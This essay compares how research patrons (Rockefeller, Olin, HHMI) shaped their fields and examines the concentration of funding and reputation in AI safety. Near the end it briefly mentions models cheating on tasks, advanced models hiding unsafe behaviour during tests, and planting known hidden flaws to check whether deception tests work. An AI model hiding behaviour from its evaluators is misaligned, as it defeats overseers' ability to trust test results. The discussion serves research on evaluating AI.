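In the 1920s Rockefeller's officers mostly avoided choosing which research to fund. They gave universities money for buildings and endowments and let committees of scientists award the fellowships, partly because they feared being accused of using the foundation's wealth to dictate the course of science. *The Management of Science* (Kohler, 1976) describes how this changed after a reorganisation in 1928. In 1932 Max Mason, the foundation's president, hired Warren Weaver, a former colleague from the University of Wisconsin, to run its natural sciences division. Weaver came from mathematics and physics, and he wanted to bring the methods of the physical sciences into biology.

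He was new to biology, so at first he relied on outside committees. As he got to know the scientists, he began to seek out applicants and pick projects himself. To do this, he needed personal contacts in eight disciplines and a sense of whose opinion to trust. He and his officers visited laboratories and kept diaries of their conversations. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, they built on contacts from the foundation's earlier programmes and persuaded researchers from other disciplines to work on biological problems.

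Weaver favoured grants of about $6,700 a year, usually for three years, to apply a physical technique to a biological question. By the end of 1934 he had chosen 39 projects, 16 of them in biochemistry and biophysics. The programme paid for Harold Urey and a group at Columbia to use heavy water in biology, and for Theodor Svedberg to develop the ultracentrifuge, which separates large molecules by spinning them very fast. It also supported Linus Pauling's research on chemical bonds and George Beadle and Edward Tatum's research on how genes control metabolism. Some money went to research on a radiation that dividing cells supposedly gave off, an idea biologists had abandoned by the end of the decade.

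The older leaders of American biochemistry were "conspicuously absent" from the list, because Weaver thought outsiders were doing the most promising work. By the late 1930s a new generation of biochemists had emerged, many of them from his programme. Holman and Bruner modelled a similar kind of selection, in which a funder changes a field without changing anyone's mind.

Some scientists objected at the time. In 1934 the trustees reviewed the foundation's programmes and asked outside experts about Weaver's. Simon Flexner, director of the Rockefeller Institute, warned that such a plan would tempt scientists to choose topics for the grants, and he questioned whether physicists should direct biology. Henry Dakin, who ran a private laboratory, wanted "less plan" and more opportunism.

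Raymond Fosdick, the trustee in charge of the review, warned that if a foundation announced an interest in a subject, plenty of institutions would "develop a zeal" for it. But he said he had got "very little" from the experts' reports, because he thought the foundation had settled the question of planned research in 1928. The trustees then saved money by abolishing the grants that universities could spend as they liked, which gave Weaver and the other officers more control.

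### Did Rockefeller make molecular biology?

Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller Foundation Establishes Molecular Biology* credits the foundation with establishing the field "almost singlehandedly". Philanthropy Roundtable is a donors' association, so it is likely to view the foundation's role generously. Weaver also coined the term "molecular biology" in 1938, which may lead people to credit him too readily with the science as well.

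Kohler gives Weaver a smaller role. Reformers in genetics and embryology were already calling for more chemistry and physics, so Weaver's idea was not new. It was new, however, for a foundation officer to plan research across a whole area of science and choose the people to do it. In a 1936 progress report, Weaver admitted that much of the money had paid for more research without changing its nature or quality. That admission is fairly credible because it did not flatter his programme. But he thought some projects, including Pauling's, would not have happened without the money, or at least not in the same way.

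The historian Lily Kay's book *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993) gives the foundation a larger and less innocent role. According to the publisher's description on Schweitzer Online, it argues that leading scientists and their patrons steered biology toward "a preconceived vision of science and society". CounterPunch's *The Meaning of Life* (2017) quotes a statement by Mason, taken from Kay's book, that the research aimed at "control through understanding". Weaver asked the trustees whether genetics might let us "breed, in the future, superior men".

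A reviewer of Kay's book replied in Caltech's *Letters* that "scientists don't think that way". Kay and the reviewer could both be right, because a scientist can take a foundation's money without sharing its hopes for society. Kohler's account also suggests that talk of human behaviour protected Weaver's programme during the Depression, when the trustees wanted research to be socially useful. After Fosdick moved sex biology and hormones to another division in 1937, Weaver pressed for more organic chemistry. So the social aims may have influenced how he promoted the programme more than which molecules his grantees studied, although he may well have believed in them.

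Pnina Abir-Am, another historian, challenged the foundation's claim to credit in a 1982 reappraisal that several colleagues disputed. She also argued that physical scientists dominated the biologists in the collaborations it arranged. Her argument does not fit all of those collaborations. A project in Chicago made less progress when it had no biologist as a partner, and one in Utrecht did well with a biologist actively involved.

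The evidence best supports the middle position, that Rockefeller steered the field. Its grants paid for expensive instruments and brought people into biology who might have stayed out. But nobody can say how much later the same discoveries would have come without the grants, and by the 1950s government and industry were funding molecular biology on a larger scale.

### How Olin got economics into law schools

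Scholars of law and economics use economic reasoning to analyse legal rules, for example by asking whether making factories pay for pollution would lead them to prevent it. Steven Teles, a political scientist, describes how the field grew in *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008). He draws on the papers of the John M. Olin Foundation, a conservative donor that hoped the approach would make lawyers more sympathetic to free markets.

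The central figure is Henry Manne, a law professor and a gifted organiser. His first attempt to bring economists and legal scholars together failed, according to ProMarket's *Henry Manne's Struggle to Institutionalize Law and Economics* (2025). In 1971 he started a summer school in economics for law professors, and Fortune's *Law and Economics 2.0* (2008) reports that he paid each of them $1,000 to attend. He later ran seminars for federal judges. Olin made its first grant in the field in 1974, giving $100,000 to Manne's centre at the University of Miami, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Linking Law and Economics*. Gindis and Medema (2022) describe that centre as a model for the ones that later opened at many leading law schools. Ash, Chen and Naidu later compared the decisions of judges who had attended Manne's seminars with those of other judges, as Farrell (2018) describes in *Law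 and Economics*. Gindis and Medema cite their study among the evidence that Manne's efforts had a lasting effect on the judiciary.

Between 1977 and 2002 the Olin Foundation spent more than $68 million on law and economics, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Olin Brings Economic Logic Into Our Legal System*. That averages only about $2.6 million a year for scholars, students, conferences, books and centres across the country. A $900,000 grant to Harvard, for instance, supported courses, research, visiting lecturers and seminars, Burlingame reported in *New Program Ties Ec and Law*.

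Teles, as quoted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, distinguishes two strategies. He calls the programmes at elite schools "Fabian" because they gradually worked into existing institutions. The other strategy, "Gramscian", was to build an alternative institution. When Manne became dean of George Mason University's law school, the university gave him unusual powers, and he built the school around libertarian ideas and law and economics.

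Many law professors opposed the approach, but it was hard to ignore, and money alone would not have produced that kind of attention. Its best-known scholar, Richard Posner, annoyed colleagues by declaring their work mistaken. The legal scholar Douglas Baird recalled that they typically replied, "No, we were only 80 percent wrong", according to the U.S. Intellectual History Blog (2014), which takes the remark from Teles.

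In *Henry Manne, Pareto in the Pines*, Gindis and Medema also doubt that organisation was enough. They argue that Manne succeeded because law schools already wanted more social science and a rival movement that applied sociology to law had failed to establish itself. If so, Olin's money influenced which social science the law schools adopted but did not create their interest in social science.

### Sixty-one professors

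A 2000 memo celebrated the Olin Foundation's student fellowships at Yale, noting that 61 former fellows were now law professors, but Yale students often become professors anyway. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Influence of the Olin Programs in Law and Economics*, a former fellow says that Yale based financial aid only on need, so Olin's money replaced aid that the school would have paid itself. He remembers no special training and no other benefit except an annual reception. The fellowship may have helped on a CV, but he doubts that it changed many careers.

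This is one person's recollection of one school, and he thinks fellows elsewhere got more. Still, it shows why a count of successful grantees is weak evidence of a funder's influence. If 50 of the 61 would have become professors without the fellowship, the fellowship added only 11, and some of those might not have worked on economics.

A separate Olin programme paid for conservatives and moderates to spend a year or two at a law school while they prepared for academic jobs. Cady (2010) quotes Teles as saying that it was too early to judge the programme and hard to separate its effect from a general change in legal culture.

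Olin also failed to control what the field became. It had little say over how elite schools used its money, and moderate liberals gradually came to dominate law and economics. The work became more mathematical, which made it less interesting to other law professors. Olin's officers had assumed that economics was inherently more conservative than most of what law schools taught, and this was only partly true.

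### Long appointments and big hits

None of this evidence compares the research of Rockefeller's or Olin's grantees with that of similar people who weren't funded. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009; journal version 2011) came closer to measuring the effect of a different kind of patron. It covers 73 life scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. Most had five-year appointments and were free to change direction, whereas the NIH paid for specified projects and typically reviewed them after three to five years.

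The Howard Hughes Medical Institute was lenient at first. About 15 per cent of investigators lost their appointment at the first review and 28 per cent of the rest at the second. Publishing more highly cited papers improved their chances of renewal only at the second review. Investigators who were not renewed got two more years of funding while they looked for other support.

For comparison, the economists took 393 scientists who had won early-career prizes but had to rely on ordinary grants. HHMI investigators already had stronger records, so the economists estimated each person's chance of appointment, *p*, from earlier publications, NIH funding and other characteristics. They then weighted each prize winner by

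p ÷ (1 − p)

A prize winner with a 50 per cent chance of appointment counts as one person, and one with a 20 per cent chance counts as a quarter of a person. After dropping people with no good match, they compared how the output of each group had changed since the appointments:

| Papers, by citations | Change for HHMI investigators relative to prize winners |
| --- | --- |
| All papers | +39% |
| Top 25 per cent | +31% |
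| Top 5 per cent | +55% |
| Top 1 per cent | +97% |

The gap did not open until four or five years after appointment, about when we would expect it if people had started riskier projects. HHMI investigators also moved further from their earlier topics and worked on slightly newer ones.

HHMI investigators also had more flops, meaning papers that did worse than anything they had published before their appointment. Depending on the weighting, they published 31 to 37 per cent more of these than the prize winners. The economists take this as a sign of risk-taking, but most of the difference may be due to HHMI investigators publishing more papers. With the weighting that gives 37 per cent more flops, they published about 25 per cent more papers overall, so any one paper was only about 9 per cent more likely to flop. It was about 80 per cent more likely to reach the top 1 per cent. The economists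 also don't compare flops before and after appointment, so these scientists may already have been taking more risks.

The result for highly cited papers is stronger, but it may not be due to patience. HHMI investigators had much more money, and per dollar they did not publish more than NIH-funded scientists. They also received better feedback. Prestige probably explains little, because an HHMI appointment had only a small effect on citations to most earlier papers. Selection is a more serious concern, because the institute looked for people who had recently had a big success, and its judges may have been good at spotting who was about to have another. The weighting cannot correct for information the judges had that the economists lacked.

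Even if the effect is real, it applies to exceptional scientists. Azoulay and his co-authors doubt that the programme would be easy to expand, because its detailed reviews take up a lot of eminent scientists' time.

### Power over grantees

The three patrons left their grantees in quite different positions:

| | Rockefeller | Olin | HHMI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chose | Weaver and his officers | Mostly the law schools, and Manne for his own programmes | Universities nominated people and a panel of scientists chose |
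| Other money | Scarce at first, plentiful by the 1950s | Law schools paid salaries, but centres needed donors | NIH grants, with two years to find them |
| Grantees who disagreed | Unknown | Elite schools kept their independence, but little is known about individuals | Unknown |

Rockefeller grantees had the most reason to worry. Before the Second World War, the large foundations were the most important patrons of academic science in the United States, since government and industry mostly did their own research. A biochemist Weaver turned down would normally have kept a university salary but might have struggled to buy an ultracentrifuge.

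Law professors don't need laboratories, so they could do without Olin's money more easily than researchers who do. The centres were more vulnerable to losing it. Olin closed in 2005, and by 2008 Fortune was reporting on a $10 million programme from another donor, the Kauffman Foundation, modelled on Manne's work.

Many HHMI investigators still applied to the NIH. They submitted fewer applications than the prize winners, and reviewers scored those applications slightly worse. NIH panels may have disliked adventurous proposals, or investigators with generous HHMI funding may have put less effort into writing their applications.

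The Rockefeller record documents disagreement from advisers much better than disagreement from grantees. Flexner could criticise the programme freely because he ran his own institute. The leading biochemists missing from the programme may have opposed Weaver's approach, but they may also have never applied, or had weaker projects. The Olin Foundation gave Harvard's centre another $10 million in 2003, according to *Law School Gets $10 Million Gift*, so it evidently tolerated some distance from its own politics. The gift doesn't show whether any individual critic lost a stipend or an invitation.

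The HHMI study did not examine disagreement. It left out three investigators who withdrew voluntarily, but they did so because they took a new administrative post or moved to another institution. Since the institute did not choose projects, its scientists also had less to disagree with.

Mario Capecchi's NIH grant is the clearest story of a grantee defying a patron. In 1980 he applied for money for three projects, and the reviewers told him to drop the third, which was to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He got the grant and put almost all his effort into that project anyway. It worked, and in 1984 the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel prize for the work in 2007. By his own account, the funding would have ended if he had failed. Scientists who took the same risk and failed are much less likely to have told anyone about it.

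Rockefeller's archives could fill part of this gap. Historians could use the officers' diaries and letters to identify grantees who criticised the programme, then check whether their grants were renewed as often as those of similar grantees who had not criticised it. They would still miss anyone who kept quiet to protect a grant.

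## How are money and reputation distributed in AI safety?

Money for AI safety is highly concentrated. One organisation, Coefficient Giving, provided roughly 70 per cent of what the main charitable funders gave in 2025, though its share will probably fall in 2026 as other funders grow. There is less data on reputation, but some well-known researchers also help decide who gets grants. Several people have said that this system punishes criticism or discourages unusual work, but nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

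Some AI safety researchers test what advanced AI systems can do or train them to follow people's intentions, while others study policy. They work at nonprofits, universities, government institutes and AI companies.

### Who pays

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mostly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) by Manifund, which is one of the small funders.

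| Funder | Gave in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff on AI safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | 18 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | not listed | 100 | 12 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 64 | 10 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | 2 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | 1 |
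| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 | 8 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | 140 |

These figures are rough. Some money appears twice because funders give to one another, and Coefficient's $1 billion for 2026 covers other catastrophic risks as well as AI. The forecasts also change quickly. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* projected $350 million from Longview and $30 million from SFF.

The funders also overlap more than they appear to. SFF mainly distributed money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, until 2026, when Moskovitz joined him and funded 46 per cent of the main round.

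The table leaves out governments and AI companies' own research. Britain's AI Security Institute runs a fund of more than £27 million for alignment research, with contributions from companies and charities. The US National Science Foundation planned to spend $20 million over 2023 and 2024, but a quarter of that came from Open Philanthropy, according to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. AI companies also support some outside researchers. Thinking Machines, for instance, offers up to $50,000 in credits for work on its platform (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026).

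There is no good current figure for what the companies spend on their own safety teams. The same overview estimated $32 million a year for four companies by multiplying the number of safety researchers by their average salary and doubling the result to cover other costs. That estimate must now be far too low, since the companies have grown enormously and safety experiments can use a lot of computing power.

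### Why estimates of Coefficient's share differ

Estimates of Coefficient's share range from about 30 to more than 70 per cent, mostly because they count different things:

| What the estimate counts | Coefficient, $m | Total, $m | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024, grants and outside programmes | 63.6 | 111.2 | 57% |
| 2024 forecast, with company teams and a UK task force | 80 | 189 | 42% |
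| 2025, funders listed by Manifund | 409 | 566 | 72% |
| 2025, same list but only Coefficient's main AI fund | 324 | 481 | 67% |
| 2026 forecast, funders listed by Manifund | 1,000 | 1,852 | 54% |

The first row comes from the overview and is close to the often-repeated figure of 60 per cent. The second comes from a reader's comment on the overview. Excluding the $30 million for company teams and the $20 million for the British task force raises the reader's figure from 42 to 58 per cent, so the two estimates are close for outside funding.

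*Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts Coefficient's share at 30 to 40 per cent of all tracked funding, based on $336 million in grants since 2017. That would require a total of $840 million to $1.1 billion, which the article neither gives nor sources. It also describes the same $336 million as Coefficient's giving to all causes, when the real figure is more than $8 billion. The estimate is unreliable, though a share of that size is possible if we include what the companies spend on their own safety teams. If they had spent $500 million in 2025, for example, Coefficient's share would have been 38 per cent.

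People also disagree about what counts as AI safety. Coefficient Giving estimated in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that climate philanthropy totalled $9–15 billion in 2024, about 20 times as much as philanthropy for AI safety and security. This implies $450–750 million for AI safety, at least four times the overview's total for the same year. The overview counted only research on risks from advanced AI, whereas Coefficient also pays for policy work and training.

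*Announcing Trace* describes a bigger database that may eventually help. It tracks $2.8 billion in grants going back to 2003, but it includes some grants for animal welfare and other causes, and Manifund warns that the totals for funders who do not report their donations are guesses.

### How much grantees depend on it

A researcher's funding dependence matters more here than Coefficient's share of the whole field. Coefficient Giving says that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source. If a grantee limits Coefficient to a share *r* of its income, each dollar from elsewhere lets it accept

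r ÷ (1 − r)

dollars from Coefficient. With a limit of one half, that is another dollar, and with a limit of one third, it is 50 cents.

Many grantees cannot have met this goal in 2025. Coefficient supplied 67 per cent of the money on Manifund's list, but its share could not have exceeded 50 per cent if every grantee had received at most half of its money from Coefficient. Unless grantees had income from outside the list, at least a third of the money must have gone to those that got most of theirs from Coefficient.

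Any funder other than Coefficient would find it very hard to support Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their users. Manifund reports that Coefficient has granted Redwood more than $70 million over two years, or about $35 million a year, which is more than half of SFF's main round for 2026. Large grants also make income erratic. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Redwood's tax filings show revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. It survived on its savings, and Coefficient awarded it about $36.6 million in November 2025, as reported in TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

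### How funders choose grants

Coefficient finds most of its AI safety grantees through its own research rather than through applications. It also publishes calls for proposals, and promises decisions on training programmes and events within three months. In September 2026 it opened a call for people to found new organisations, with grants from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

Some of the other funders are harder for a stranger to approach. Macroscopic does not answer most proposals, the Astralis Foundation takes no unsolicited ones, and the OpenAI Foundation has no application route for AI safety. But they occasionally invite applications. Astralis, with Macroscopic, offered about $10 million through *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* for work on countries other than the US and China. The funders asked for an initial application that should take less than an hour and promised a final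 decision within eight weeks.

SFF relies on part-time evaluators (twelve in 2026, two of them anonymous) who estimate how much good each additional dollar given to an applicant would do. The funders decide how much weight to give each evaluator. To be sure of an evaluation, an applicant first needs a small, quick grant from one of about 40 "speculators", who each have $400,000 to $500,000 to give away. More than 95 per cent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had such a grant. This is a barrier for someone with no contacts, but not a very high one, since any one of the speculators can make the grant.

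SFF also asked nine organisations to comment on 30 to 35 proposed grants in 2026. One of the organisations was FAR AI, which SFF has funded. SFF says the organisations cannot approve or veto grants, but an organisation that needs grants can still comment on who else should receive them.

Grantmakers also ask people they trust about applicants. These references leave no public record, so outsiders cannot tell whether they provide useful information or just help friends. *We're building grantmaking.ai* claims that established funders are especially well suited to repeat grantees and projects already in their networks. The claim comes from people building a rival platform, but it fits how the funders describe their own methods.

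Another route is regranting, where a funder gives individual researchers a budget to give out as they choose. In 2023 four regrantors gave Timaeus, a new research group, its first $143,000. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which won a $160 million grant from Coefficient, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*. The early funding may have mattered a great deal, but Manifund chose this example for a fundraising appeal, and we don't know what happened to similar groups it turned down.

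### Where researchers judge one another's work

AI safety papers go through several kinds of review, and some are not reviewed at all. Researchers post preprints without waiting for referees, and companies publish research on their own websites. Researchers also submit many papers to double-blind machine learning conferences such as ICLR.

Much of the discussion takes place on forums, especially LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Readers comment on a post within hours and vote on it, usually knowing who wrote it. On LessWrong, votes from users with more "karma", the points earned from earlier votes, can count for more. This is useful if those users have better judgement, but it also gives people who are already popular more say over what becomes popular.

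Lightcone Infrastructure now helps distribute both attention and money. It runs LessWrong and Lightcone Commons, where funders can defer to evaluators who assess applications. The fifteen evaluators include Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders. Some ties between evaluators and applicants are hard to avoid in a field this small, but nobody has published the records needed to study their effect, such as scores for rejected proposals along with each evaluator's ties.

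### New money from AI company staff

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. According to Pollard's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), the company's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. Anthropic also matches employees' gifts of shares and plans to put 5 per cent of its stock into a public benefit fund.

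Little of this money is available yet. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. A widely quoted projection puts the charitable wealth of Anthropic's founders and staff and the OpenAI Foundation at $370 billion, with an assumed tenth of it spent each year. If AI safety received 1 per cent of that spending, it would get $370 million a year, almost as much as Coefficient gave in 2025.

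More donors might not mean more independent decisions, because many of them may follow the same advisers. Coefficient already advises more than 20 people who give significant amounts to AI safety. The donors' fortunes could also shrink together. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), Manifund's founder says he suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth also depends heavily on AI.

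Gifts from Anthropic's staff create a more direct conflict for organisations that evaluate Anthropic. METR, which tests advanced models, refuses money from AI companies and their executives, while Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from the companies. Several other nonprofits had no published policy on gifts from AI companies' staff in March 2026, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* The article discloses that Coefficient is Transformer's main funder.

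### The dominant-buyer argument

Critics on the forums compare Coefficient's position to a monopsony, a market with many sellers and only one buyer. A researcher it rejects may have nowhere else to go, so people design projects around what its staff will like. If those staff misjudge an approach, hardly anyone else can afford to keep it going. Organisations may also stop proposing work they expect Coefficient to reject, and those missing proposals would never appear in its records.

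Coefficient Giving accepts much of this. It describes its share as "concentrated", wants other funders to correct its blind spots, and admits it was slow to expand funding for technical safety research. It also says it can usually offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants, partly because Good Ventures declines some good projects. These admissions come from an appeal for donors whom Coefficient hopes to advise. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July 2026 that he did not expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role" in future.

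The main objection to having more funders is that a harmful project needs only one of them to back it. If each of five independent funders has a 5 per cent chance of backing such a project by mistake, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 per cent. But good projects also need only one backer. If each funder has a 50 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a good project, all five would reject it only 3 per cent of the time. More funders therefore seem better for most research, but funders have good reason to consult each other about projects that could do serious harm.

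### What dissenters report

The best-known account comes from Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, then researchers at Oxford and Cambridge. In their 2021 paper, *Democratising Risk*, they argued that the study of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential, relied too much on one techno-utopian view of the future. In a forum post about writing it, they said they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over disagreements about whether to publish, and whether funders would stop supporting them and their institutions. They also said some people had tried to prevent publication.

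This is testimony from two people about a neighbouring field that shares many funders with AI safety. On money, it describes what people feared funders would do, not an actual withdrawal of a grant. But the same fear might have made two less determined authors give up.

Later complaints are mostly about being refused funding. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group because it serves Anthropic's interests. Coefficient's co-founder Holden Karnofsky does work at Anthropic and is married to its president, but the refusal alone doesn't show why Coefficient made it. According to TNW, Berger told Semafor, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." Moskovitz and Tuna have moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit, so they would not profit personally from favouring the company.

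*Who Funds the Watchdogs* quotes the founder of Coordinal Research, whose $1 million request Coefficient declined, as writing that there was "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". He also thought the system produced too little of the work the field most needed. A rejected applicant could believe this even if the funder had judged him fairly.

In *Dan Braun's Shortform* (Braun, 2026), a researcher similarly complains that jobs and funding discourage ambitious research. Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood, replied that one ambitious programme to explain the inner workings of AI models had probably been bad for the field because it took people away from other work. Whether the incentives are a problem therefore depends partly on which research deserved support.

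In a clearer case of a funder reacting to what someone said, SFF withdrew a grant recommendation in October 2026 because of the recipient's public statements, which it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". Manifund does not report what the statements were, so this may have had nothing to do with scientific dissent. Still, other grantees now know that they can lose funding over public statements.

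Nobody appears to have published a survey on whether fear of a funder has changed what AI safety researchers study or publish. Braun's comment had 152 karma, so readers evidently liked it, but we can't tell from LessWrong votes how many researchers have held something back.

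## Which findings carry over to AI safety?

Several of the findings probably carry over to AI safety. Rejected applicants are likely to give up, famous names to get kinder judgements, and reviewers to favour people they know. Funders are also likely to change the field by choosing which researchers to support. The danger of sharing results too freely probably doesn't apply to the field as a whole, and it is uncertain whether the other findings carry over. Hardly anyone has tested any of these findings in AI safety, so these conclusions depend on whether the conditions behind each original finding hold there.

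| Finding | What produces it | Does AI safety meet the condition? | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rejected applicants don't reapply | They don't know how close they came, or can't afford to stay in research | Mostly | Likely |
| Famous names get better judgements | Judges see the name and find the work hard to assess | Yes on forums and in grant applications, partly at conferences | Likely |
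| Connected reviewers do favours | Judges have personal ties to the people they judge | Yes | Likely |
| Connected reviewers choose better | They have accurate knowledge that strangers lack | Partly | Uncertain |
| Leading figures deter outsiders | Outsiders expect to lose, or not to get a hearing | In some areas | Uncertain |
| The field closes questions too early | Nobody runs tests that could prove the majority wrong | For some questions | Uncertain |
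| Sharing results kills good ideas | Few researchers, faint evidence, and nobody exploring unpopular options | Only in small specialties | Unlikely |
| Funders select a field's methods | Methods differ, and the funder's favourites train the newcomers | Yes | Likely |
| Dependent researchers stay silent | They fear a funder they can't easily replace | Partly | Uncertain |

### Giving up after a rejection

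Academic grant winners pull ahead mainly because they apply again more often than unsuccessful applicants. Consistent with this, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* found that British researchers who won an early-career grant later raised more research income but overall did no better on other academic measures.

Rejection may harm careers more in AI safety than in biology. A biologist who loses a grant often still has a university post, but someone who fails to get an AI safety fellowship may have to take a job in another field. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* examines rejection letters from more than 20 organisations. Almost all the organisations invited people to reapply, but many sent applicants who narrowly missed out the same letter as everyone else they rejected. Lateral Workshop did better by telling its strongest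 rejected applicants that they had come close, and ML4Good had seven versions of its letter. The post has no figures on how many people reapplied, so we can't tell how much the letters matter.

AI safety applicants can try many programmes, and some decisions are quick. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report that the Long-Term Future Fund, whose grants averaged about $37,000, accepted 37 per cent of applications between January 2022 and April 2023. NIH committees in Li's study funded only 21 per cent. The fund's median response time was 29 days. Competition has since become much tougher in some places. Applications to MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*.

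### Names on forums and at conferences

An outsider can publish on LessWrong immediately, which no journal allows. But readers see the author's name and often have little else to go on. Names seem to matter most when quality is hard to judge. *An alignment journal features and policies*, written by the team behind a planned journal, says that informally published work often lacks deep expert review unless it is very popular. An unknown author with a bad idea may therefore never hear what is wrong with it.

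Double-blind conferences protect unknown authors better, though preprints weaken this protection. Adam Gleave, the founder of FAR AI, told Transformer that people have usually already seen a conference's big papers on Twitter. The planned journal would keep reviewers anonymous during review, partly to protect junior reviewers from reprisals. But it would announce submissions publicly, so reviewers would probably know whose work they were judging.

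A company's reputation may also attract citations. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for their safety and reliability work than any major American university it tracked. Prestige could explain the gap, but the companies also have better access to advanced models and may do more useful work.

### Friends and experts as judges

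The NIH keeps an applicant's colleagues and co-authors out of its decisions. That would be difficult in AI safety, because grantmakers and researchers are often former colleagues. METR, for instance, has hired people who used to work at the grantmakers Coefficient and Longview. Transformer, which Coefficient funds, says that people generally seem to handle such conflicts in good faith. Good faith rules out deliberate favours, but a grantmaker can still sincerely find a friend's ideas more convincing than a stranger's.

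Being known is an advantage partly because the people choosing already have information about you. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently chosen members for a new team, told Transformer that it was "just so much easier" to take someone he already knew, because he had to vet strangers. This saves time, even if a stranger would have been just as good.

Insiders' knowledge slightly outweighed their favouritism at the NIH, but it is less clear that it would in AI safety. Li could compare reviewers' choices with papers that appeared soon afterwards. Many AI safety projects concern systems that don't exist yet, so a grantmaker may not learn for years, if ever, whether a project helped. Insiders' knowledge should be more useful for work that produces quick results, such as a new way to catch current models cheating on a task.

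Outsiders will also find it hard to check for favouritism using public records. In the period above, 52 of the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees asked Bergal and colleagues not to publish reports on their grants. These grantees may have had good reasons, such as privacy.

### Do leading figures keep outsiders away?

Newcomers are still entering AI safety. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history built from a table of 323 events, records 24 organisations founded in 2024, more than in any other year. But prominent researchers could still be deterring some people from entering. When star life scientists died, papers by outsiders rose by only about 9 per cent. AI safety is growing so fast that it could be losing a similar share of its potential entrants without anyone noticing.

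The newcomers may also mostly share the leaders' outlook. *Intellectual diversity in AI safety* criticizes insiders for treating people as not worth talking to until they accept the basic premises, roughly those of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and some of Yudkowsky's writing. The Alignment Forum admits people only after they earn "significant trust" from existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. However, the forum advises applicants to earn that trust by posting good work on LessWrong, which is open to everyone.

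Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the divide between AI safety and AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms such as biased decisions. In 6,442 conference papers from the two camps, about 83 per cent of co-author ties stayed within one camp, and 5 per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between them. The split is less sharp than it first appears, because about half of the authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both camps. Researchers also tend to write papers with others who study the same topic, so the split is only weak evidence of gatekeeping.

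Some outsiders may stay away for the same practical reason as in biology. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers think they must work in industry to study the most advanced models. It is sensible for an academic to avoid competing with a company on its own model, whether or not the company's researchers welcome outsiders.

### Closing questions too early

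Researchers can check many claims about current models by rerunning them. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) notes that a computational paper can cost under $1,000. A mistake about how a public model behaves should therefore not last as long as one in Alzheimer's research, where a decisive trial takes years and is very expensive.

It is unclear how often anyone makes these checks. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) looked at ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. Navaie coded the papers alone, and with only ten, the true share citing such a check could be as high as 28 per cent. The measure also seems unfair to new papers, because papers usually appear before anyone could have replicated them. Without the same count for ordinary machine learning papers, we can't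 say that alignment research is worse. The planned journal may not help much at first. In *An alignment journal coming soon*, its managing editors, Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, describe an initial focus on theory, and the team said in the comments that it had no plans yet to publish replications.

Testing models for deception is harder. Navaie points out that an advanced model may hide unsafe behaviour during a test. If the test finds nothing, either the model is honest or the test is too weak. Physicists faced the same problem with Weber's detectors. Researchers can train a model to have a known hidden flaw and see whether the test finds it, much as Weber's critics fed artificial pulses into their own bars. Weber's objection applies here too, since a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose by itself.

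Researchers still debate claims about future systems, although these are the hardest claims to test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists problems that researchers around the world agree are worth studying, and says that its contributors disagree about which should come first. This disagreement is good evidence that the field's priorities remain open, but weaker evidence about assumptions that nearly everyone shares, because nobody would think to list those as disagreements.

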